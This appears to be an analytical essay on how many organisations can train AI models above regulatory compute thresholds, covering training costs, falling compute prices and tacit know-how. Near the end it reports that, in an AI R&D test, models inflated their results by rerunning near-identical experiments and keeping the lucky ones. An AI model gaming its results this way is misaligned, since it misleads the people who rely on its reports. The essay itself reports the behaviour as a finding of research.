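The public record for the 10^26 threshold seems to be out of date. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released fourteen months earlier. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of about fivefold a year, the largest run should have grown more than sixfold in that time.

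Some of the gap may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, because chips were scarce and OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply through reasoning training. But companies have bought a great deal of computing power since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It is likely that some companies had trained models larger than Grok 4 by then, and that outsiders lack the details to estimate how much compute those models took.

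### Inflection, Aramco and the missing open developers

Inflection, an American start-up, reported that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list includes models at exactly that figure, whereas the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies only above it. It is even less clear whether the company's next model, Inflection-2.5, reached 10^25. Inflection said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks.

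In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, and the rest of the company turned to software for businesses. More than a year later, the list still included two Inflection models and none from Microsoft, although Microsoft now employed many of the people who had trained the Inflection models.

If Inflection kept its weights, it could technically still release a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Doing so would make very little difference, because in July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which used nearly four times as much training compute. A few months earlier, Rahman and colleagues had found that the largest downloadable model was Falcon-180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit on open-weight release at 10^25 FLOP would now come too late, so the organisations that matter are those that could release something much better than an early 10^25 model.

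Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, is on the list for a model called Metabrain. The model's estimated training compute is only 10% above the threshold, and Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision, so Aramco may not belong there. If it does, it has crossed the threshold without becoming a leading AI developer. A rich organisation can buy compute much more easily than it can learn to use it well. Aramco is therefore better evidence that such organisations could pay for a large training run than that they could release a frontier model.

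The opposite error is more serious. The mid-2025 list omits DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that have released some of the strongest open models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. The published figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2 give almost the same result. A slightly better estimate would not have put either model over the threshold.

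DeepSeek is absent from the list partly because it shared details of its training. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, it was the only developer of reasoning models they knew of that had done so in detail. Without that information, Epoch AI might have had to estimate DeepSeek's training compute from benchmark scores. In tests of that method, the estimate for the earlier DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The same error would have put DeepSeek-V3 at about 1.4 × 10^25 and on the list. Including it would have made the list more useful for counting potential releasers, because an estimate based on benchmark scores is partly a measure of capability.

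In 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon each had an open model among the strongest in the comparisons above, but only Z.ai was on the mid-2025 list. Four companies are a small sample, and some of the other three may have crossed the 10^25 threshold since. But a government that had used the threshold in mid-2025 to decide whom to invite to talks on open weights would have left out those three.

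### Who could do it now

A list of past training runs doesn't show how many organisations could cross the threshold today. It includes some that have since lost their teams, and it omits others that have the means but have never trained a model that large, or never disclosed one.

Hardware for a training run of 10^25 operations is no longer scarce. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, about 2,600 chips could finish one in three months. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and could in theory do the same work in about eight hours.

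In late 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power. Of these, only Google and Meta were on the mid-2025 list. The five companies rent many of their chips to others, so ownership alone does not make Oracle a frontier developer. But Amazon and Microsoft also have teams that train models, so it would be odd to leave them out of a count of present capacity.

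If we remove Inflection from the twelve organisations on the list and add Moonshot, DeepSeek, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, we get a rough count of sixteen for 10^25. Alibaba is included because its Qwen-2.5 72B was only about a fifth below that threshold. The count is a judgement based on incomplete information, and keeping Aramco in it is generous, but sixteen is probably closer than twelve to the number of organisations that could train a model of that size now.

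At 10^26 the requirement rises to about 26,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. All five could very probably manage such a run. If the estimate that Moonshot had several thousand chips is right, it probably could not have done so in a reasonable time in mid-2026. Larger Chinese companies may be able to, but there is too little data to say how many.

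Still more organisations could reach 10^25 FLOP within a year if they can rent chips and put together a capable team. Candidates include the developers of the 22 doubtful models, some of whom may have crossed the threshold already, and organisations that have trained models at around 10^24 FLOP and can afford to scale up tenfold. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that working out which organisations could build large models would be useful but was "beyond the scope" of their project. The answer depends heavily on how hard it is to recruit people with the right experience, and a database of finished models does not measure this.

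### Errors in both directions

Epoch AI's counts cover only notable, publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate, so they miss models that nobody discloses. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and had another 86 possible ones that they could not confirm. Some commercial chatbots, for example, might have run on their developer's own large model or on one of OpenAI's. Developers may also have trained models for internal use and never announced them.

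Some developers also used to go unnoticed because of language barriers. Rahman and colleagues found many unfamiliar Chinese models by searching Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter", and they also searched in 14 other languages. Epoch AI later automated these searches. Developers that announce their models are now less likely to go unnoticed for long, but the searches don't help find developers that want to remain secret.

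Legal reporting does not fully solve the problem. The legal commentator Zhang Ying notes in Huxiu that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. It is therefore open to interpretation whether the Act's duties apply to a powerful model that a company never intends to sell. A developer with no European customers may also have no reason to report to the Commission.

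Counts of past entrants can instead be too high, because they still include organisations that have since lost their team, their money or their interest in large models. Inflection is the only clear case among the twelve, so the mid-2025 count was probably only slightly too high, but the error will grow as the list gets older.

These errors need not cancel out. Missing a capable developer does more harm than keeping a former one such as Inflection, because an agreement cannot include a company that its members do not know about. If each actor independently has the illustrative 5% annual chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a year is 46% with twelve actors. Removing Inflection lowers it to 43%, while using the rough count of sixteen raises it to 56%.

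## The falling cost of a given capability and the rising cost of the frontier

The number of organisations that can cross a compute threshold depends largely on the cost of a training run. The best-documented cost for a strong model is the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful run. When DeepSeek became famous a month after the report, many people mistook the figure for the full cost of catching up with the American leaders.

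### One run at $2 an hour

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model can read at once took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, so the total of 2.788 million chip-hours cost $5.576 million.

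V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

**C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

Epoch AI found no evidence for some observers' suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its costs. The reported chip-hours imply that the chips ran at only about 23% of their peak speed, so a more efficient team could have done the same run for less. The reported hours also look believable because the general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3.

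Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 took, for roughly eleven and a half times as much compute. DeepSeek therefore did about as much computation per chip-hour as Meta, and it saved money because V3's design needed fewer operations.

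DeepSeek's price excludes its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see whether it matters. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that one of V3's main innovations, a way to shrink the memory a model needs for earlier text, took a team several months to develop. The price also leaves out salaries, data and any earlier failed runs. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, and the 5,000 hours of post-training probably don't include the work of making that model.

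DeepSeek's reported training cost assumes rented chips, so it leaves out the cost of buying a cluster. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the price of 50,000 chips of the generation DeepSeek used at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have cost about $41 million, seven times the reported figure.

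Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 such chips in total, and that it spent about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million on running them. These are outside estimates, and Amodei's $1 billion figure doesn't independently confirm them because he took the number of chips from SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek also shared the hardware with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded the company, and the two used it for trading and serving customers as well. Only part of the $1.6 billion therefore went toward V3, but even a twentieth would be $80 million.

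Company accounts are better evidence for the missing costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on all their research computing with the estimated cost of their final runs. Final runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If DeepSeek divided its spending in similar proportions, V3 took between $25 million and $58 million of computing in total. These shares are very uncertain, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. Even so, a newcomer can reasonably estimate its total computing cost by multiplying the cost of the final run by four to ten.

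### Amodei's reply

Amodei argued that V3's cost was close to the existing trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He assumed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year and that V3's lower capability should halve the cost again, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. DeepSeek's figure fits this if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less, V3 cost more than the trend implied.

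Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, and the factor of two is his own judgement. But Epoch AI also thought DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American developers in efficiency. Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American developers seems less convincing, because OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024 alone, about twice what Patel and colleagues estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers and their operation.

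If V3 was close to the trend, other competent teams with a similar budget could soon have trained a similar model. That would be less reassuring than if V3 had been an outlier, because more developers would be able to release the weights of such a model.

### R1 and the models of 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 chip-hours for an experimental version, 41,000 for R1 itself and 5,000 for preparing data. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $294,000. This is in addition to the roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

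DeepSeek disclosed the figure only in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. Before that, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, and Patel and colleagues had suggested that DeepSeek withheld R1's compute because disclosing it would have revealed that the company had more chips than it claimed. That explanation is less likely given the hours DeepSeek later reported, which would have needed only 512 chips for less than two weeks, although those hours exclude trial runs on a smaller model.

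V3's weights were already public, so another team could have started from V3, as DeepSeek did, and paid only the second, much smaller cost. Amodei expected such low costs to be temporary because developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, and spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought very large gains. He wrote that companies were already working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

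Outsiders mostly have to estimate the costs of 2026 models from compute. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training cost about $1.6 million per 10^24 FLOP, which gives a rough rate for converting compute to dollars. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and would have cost about $16 million at V3's rate. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding and merged them into one, which may have pushed the total past 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek judges V4-Pro's reasoning to be about three to six months behind the frontier.

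| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Basis for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | At least $4.6 million | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Up to $100 million | Press report |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $62 million | Reported hours at $2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | Reported hours at $2 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | About $800 million | V3's rate |
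| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | About $16 million | V3's rate |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 1.9 × 10^25 (rough) | About $31 million | V3's rate |

The last three costs could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the one for Kimi K3 by more. They also exclude the cost of earlier experiments. But such errors are too small to explain the cost gap between K3 and Grok 4. The bank UBS estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones (Li, 2026, *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*).

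A developer that already has a strong model can also improve it without paying for pre-training again. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training. In October 2026 the new version scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs let more organisations reach a given capability, but they also let the richest organisations go further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put both effects into one simple model. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations that depends on the price of hardware. Those operations then produce a level of performance, p, that depends on how good the algorithms are:

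**p = fₐ(fₕ(i))**

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Because both improve over time, the investment needed to reach any fixed level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any fixed investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

In a simplified example, three groups of actors benefit from a series of improvements that each lower the cost of training a model with a given capability. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as small AI developers or big companies that build AI into their products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, have very little to spend. At the start, nobody can build a model with some dangerous ability, X. After one round of improvement the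 large investors can, after another the secondary actors can, and after a third even an individual can. By then the large investors have gone far beyond X, because each improvement helped them too.

This explains how the number of developers above a fixed line can keep rising while the number near the frontier hardly changes. It also gives a natural reason to limit release, which is to preserve the time between the first round and the third, when defenders can prepare with help from the leaders' stronger models. A single open-weight release of a model with ability X would end that period, because individuals would no longer need to train such a model themselves.

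The model makes a prediction that we can check against the open developers. Suppose costs fall by a factor of g every year and a follower spends 1/k as much as the leader. The follower then reaches the leader's present capability after

**delay = log k / log g years**

If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the frontier developers should be about 20 months behind them. UBS's estimate suggests that the leading Chinese developers spend about a tenth as much on training, yet they trail by only three to six months on general ability. Private tests show a larger gap of eight to ten months, but that is still only about half of the expected 20.

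The most likely reason is that followers get more from each dollar. Pilz and colleagues assumed at first that everyone benefits equally from better methods, though they expected that leaders would in fact benefit more, because they employ many of the best researchers and keep their discoveries to themselves. But followers can save on experiments by watching which ideas work for others, and they can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Denain and Wu used company accounts to check whether followers put a larger share of their computing into final runs, as they should be able to if they learn from the leaders. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. The short lags are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the second group of actors arrives sooner than the model implies.

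### How fast costs are moving

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result. The oldest estimates come from image recognition. Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later study of the decade to 2022 found that the compute required halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year.

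Estimates for language models tend to be higher. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year, and Patel and colleagues reported the same figure. They also attribute a tenfold figure to Amodei, but his essay uses fourfold throughout. Moonshot claims a smaller gain for K3, about 2.5-fold over the year since K2.

Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and matched GPT-4o, a later version, on many benchmarks. It took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. This slightly understates the gain, since V3 was a better model than GPT-4. But some of the apparent progress may come from copying, as Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek trained partly on data from OpenAI's models. A gain of between 2.5-fold and 4-fold a year seems the most reasonable estimate for language models,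 and anything near tenfold looks too high.

Cheaper hardware adds to these gains. Pilz and colleagues found that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021 (about 1.4-fold growth a year). Those data are old, and the market price of computing doesn't always fall as the hardware improves. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek's success had pushed up the price of renting Nvidia's chips, because cheaper AI increased demand for it.

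While the cost of reaching a given capability has fallen, the cost of training a frontier model has risen. Epoch AI found that the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. If hardware provided 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on the largest runs must have grown about threefold a year. This fits well with the rise from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to as much as $100 million for GPT-4, less than three years later. Pilz and colleagues cite a much slower estimate, in which large investors double their spending on training only every two years. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT figures, or with the total of about $500 million that OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024.

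Amodei's explanation is that companies spend the savings from better methods on training bigger models, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that when Kimi K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, analysts still expected demand for computing to keep rising.

### Three years of falling costs

Suppose that a final training run at today's frontier costs $1 billion. This is a round number a little above the estimate for Grok 4, since nobody outside the leading companies knows what their newest models cost. If algorithms improve a-fold and hardware h-fold each year, the same capability will cost

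**$1 billion / (a × h)^t**

after t years. A slow estimate takes the 1.7-fold improvement from image recognition and the 1.4-fold improvement in hardware, so that costs fall about 2.4-fold a year. A fast estimate takes fourfold for algorithms and the same figure for hardware, which makes about 5.7-fold.

| Years from now | Slow estimate | Fast estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
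| 1 | $420 million | $180 million |
| 2 | $180 million | $31 million |
| 3 | $75 million | $5.5 million |

If experiments cost four to ten times as much as the final training run, the total cost is $4 billion to $10 billion today. After three years, it falls to $300 million to $750 million on the slow estimate and $22 million to $55 million on the fast one.

At today's price, roughly two kinds of organisation can pay: the technology giants together with the AI developers they fund, and the governments of rich countries. Under the slow estimate, large companies in other industries, such as oil producers and banks, could join them by the end of 2029. So could second-tier AI developers like Z.ai, whose $216 million a year on research computing would cover the lower end of the range in less than a year and a half. Under the fast estimate, ordinary venture-backed start-ups, groups of research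 universities and very rich individuals could also afford it, making seven kinds in all. This sorting is a judgement, and most organisations that could pay would have no reason to.

The true figure probably lies between the two columns. If costs fell fourfold a year, Amodei's figure for the trend, the final run would cost about $16 million after three years, roughly what DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have cost at V3's rate. Several companies already train models on that scale and publish them. At that rate of decline, if an agreement set its limit at today's frontier, an open developer could reach that capability on an ordinary budget within three years.

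If spending on the largest runs kept growing threefold a year, a frontier run would cost about $27 billion at the end of the same period. Very few organisations could pay that. A limit that moved with the frontier would affect only those few and the organisations closest behind them.

### What money does not buy

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem is bans on shipments of advanced chips, and has never been money. Export controls matter most for very large clusters. Amodei argues that a company might hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be hard to smuggle. DeepSeek's V3 needed only about 2,000 chips. As a given capability requires fewer chips, the controls can still limit a country's largest training runs but lose their ability to limit smaller ones.

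Moonshot's position in 2026 shows the same pattern. According to Tencent Technology, it probably had no large installations of Nvidia systems newer than Hopper. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had to suspend new subscriptions after K3's launch because the surge in users left it short of computing capacity. That shortage would be a serious weakness in a company that depended on selling access, but it doesn't prevent a release of weights, since people who download the model supply their own hardware.

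Money also can't immediately buy methods that the leading developers keep secret. Pilz and colleagues note that such methods spread mainly when they leak, when employees change jobs and when other teams discover them independently. Chinese developers have made it easier for others to learn methods by publishing much of what they know. Tencent Technology argues that K3's technical report has made the recipe for training a model of nearly three trillion parameters available to others.

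The recipe is still hard to use well. In theory, about 70 chips have enough memory to hold K3's weights, and about a thousand could train it, but chips that share one model must constantly send each other data. V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of these experts sit on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that one of the necessary transfers, repeated over all the training data, could have kept the cluster's main network busy for more than eleven days. All the transfers together could have taken longer than the 55 days of pre-training.

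DeepSeek solved this by sending data while the chips were still calculating, and by making experts close together in the network more likely to handle the same tokens. It still reached only 23% of the chips' peak speed. A newcomer with the same chips and the same published design, but no engineers experienced in this work, would pay for many more hours of chip time and might never finish the run.

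## Skilled teams and tacit knowledge as a limit

If few engineers know how to run a very large training job, that shortage may limit the number of frontier developers more than chips or money do. The argument is that frontier training takes know-how that published papers leave out, and that few people have it, most of whom already work for a leading developer. If so, fewer organizations have a capable team than have enough chips, and a count based on hardware is too high.

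The conclusion holds only while the know-how stays scarce. People can learn it on the job, and engineers can build it into software that others download. If that happens quickly, a shortage of staff delays newcomers but does not keep them out.

### Lasers that would not lase

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put in writing. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell", as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach someone else.

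The classic study of tacit knowledge is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which examined how laboratories learned to build a new laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and physicists elsewhere tried to build their own. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could make another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

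In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a common mistake among people who built a laser from a circuit diagram. They naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the capacitor on a frame close to the electrode.

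Even the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group could not achieve that precision and lost perhaps six months. Meanwhile, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

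Some physicists also withheld information. One said to Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A company that publishes a technical report while competing for customers has at least as much reason to leave details out.

The shortage of know-how for building TEA lasers did not last long. By 1974 two or three firms were selling them, and one British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one. Other skills have taken much longer to spread. Western physicists needed about 20 years to repeat a set of Russian measurements on sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

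### Fifty bomb designers

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they take large budgets and big organisations. A chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. American designers had programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they still used judgement to decide which results to trust. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

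Even brilliant physicists underestimated how much practical work building an atomic bomb would take. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Within three years the laboratory employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be easy.

Copying was slow as well. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Part of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, is a cleaner test because it had access to Los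 Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs still failed, although Dennis notes that its designers had also chosen unfamiliar materials and methods.

MacKenzie acknowledges that some of the designers who stressed the importance of judgement were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to exaggerate how much judgement mattered. The Soviet and Livermore programmes also both succeeded eventually. Outsiders seem able to work out a good deal for themselves, too. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they did, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they never had to build it, and tacit knowledge matters most at that stage.

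Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but probably does not stop it. He also points out that standard equipment can later replace a rare skill. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and now a laboratory can buy a machine that does it.

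AI know-how should spread faster than knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, because AI researchers can usually take a job with a competitor and engineers can try most ideas cheaply on small models, whereas weapons designers had a limited number of nuclear tests. The main exception is know-how about problems that appear only at full scale, where each failed attempt can cost millions of dollars.

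### Behemoth and the price of researchers

Meta's experience shows that chips and money are not enough to stay at the frontier. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens. By those figures, its training compute was almost sixteen times that of DeepSeek-V3. A month later Meta postponed the release, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

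Meta then tried to buy the expertise. In June it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but the New York Times later reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

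Such offers suggest that the best researchers are scarce, but they are poor evidence that a newcomer needs researchers of that caliber. A researcher's value to a company rises with the amount of compute they direct. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year. A researcher who made all of that spending 1% more productive would be worth about $400 million a year to Anthropic, while the same improvement would save a developer with a $50 million budget only $500,000.

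Behemoth is also weaker evidence for the talent argument than it appears. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1-405B, so it had people who could run a large cluster. Its trouble with Behemoth probably came from its design and data choices, and a company that gets those wrong can still publish a strong model. Microsoft's slow start after hiring most of Inflection's staff better shows how long expertise takes to produce results.

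### What newcomers started with

Several companies that started in 2023 got close to the frontier within about two years. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, about a year and a half after its founding. xAI was less than two years old when its training compute passed 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot took a little longer, releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025.

All of these companies started with people who had relevant experience. xAI's founders came from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had done his doctorate in the United States and worked on language models at Google. The ability to build the lasers Collins studied also spread through people who had already worked with one.

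DeepSeek fits that pattern less well. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that it had about 150 staff and recruited only within China. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the roughly 200 people named on its papers had never studied or worked abroad. DeepSeek had inherited experience from High-Flyer, which had run large clusters of AI chips for years, but most of its staff must have learned frontier training in China, from published work and their own experiments. So a country can produce a frontier team without a stream of people from American laboratories.

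Written sources have also become much better, and some developers now publish working software along with their technical reports. In February 2025 DeepSeek released DeepEP, its code for sending tokens between a model's experts on different chips, so a newcomer can download a solution instead of developing its own. The Allen Institute for AI goes further with its smaller OLMo models, publishing their training data, code and intermediate versions.

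Detailed instructions do not remove the need for help. Collins mentions an unusually complete article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors, and changed the material of its electrodes after the call. Code is easier to copy than an electrode, but it still has to run on a cluster with different chips, networking and faults.

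Employees who change companies can take their skills to new developers. Suppose that each of twelve developers employs 100 people who have worked on a large training run, and that a tenth of them leave every year, for a total of 120. If only a quarter of those who leave join newcomers, and a new team needs ten experienced people to train the rest, there would be enough for three new teams a year. These numbers are guesses, but departures would still matter unless the estimates were several times too high. The American bomb designers, by contrast, worked for two government laboratories and could not take their skills to a start-up.

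### AI systems as substitute staff

A newcomer might also get some of the missing expertise from AI systems. Two tests from October 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much expertise these systems can supply.

The more encouraging one comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them, part of what researchers call taste. The model under test reads a research problem and describes an experiment. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all.

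Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same eight tasks, the same coding agent and the same limits to 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

**compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours / model's chip-hours**

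If an expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks suit AI systems partly because they come with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. In the transcripts they reviewed, the best human experts first measured the random variation between runs and then ignored smaller improvements, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A task that fits on one chip also leaves out the problems of running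 thousands of chips together, where a newcomer most needs experienced staff.

The models look much less capable in the second test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

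Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the lucky ones, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A newcomer without experts would struggle to notice that the results were inflated.

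The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use very different human standards. TasteVal compares a model with an expert who has a few days and one chip, while Owen and Bye compare it with finished research that they chose because it had worked. TasteVal also rewards good use of known methods. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human submissions.

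A company that wants to catch up mostly needs to apply known methods well, so its position is closer to the situation in TasteVal. For such a company, Owen and Bye's most worrying finding is that newer models, like the laser builders, could not get a published method to work fully, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra used a partial version of the method and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. This is only one method, though, and a human team working from the same paper might also have needed several attempts.
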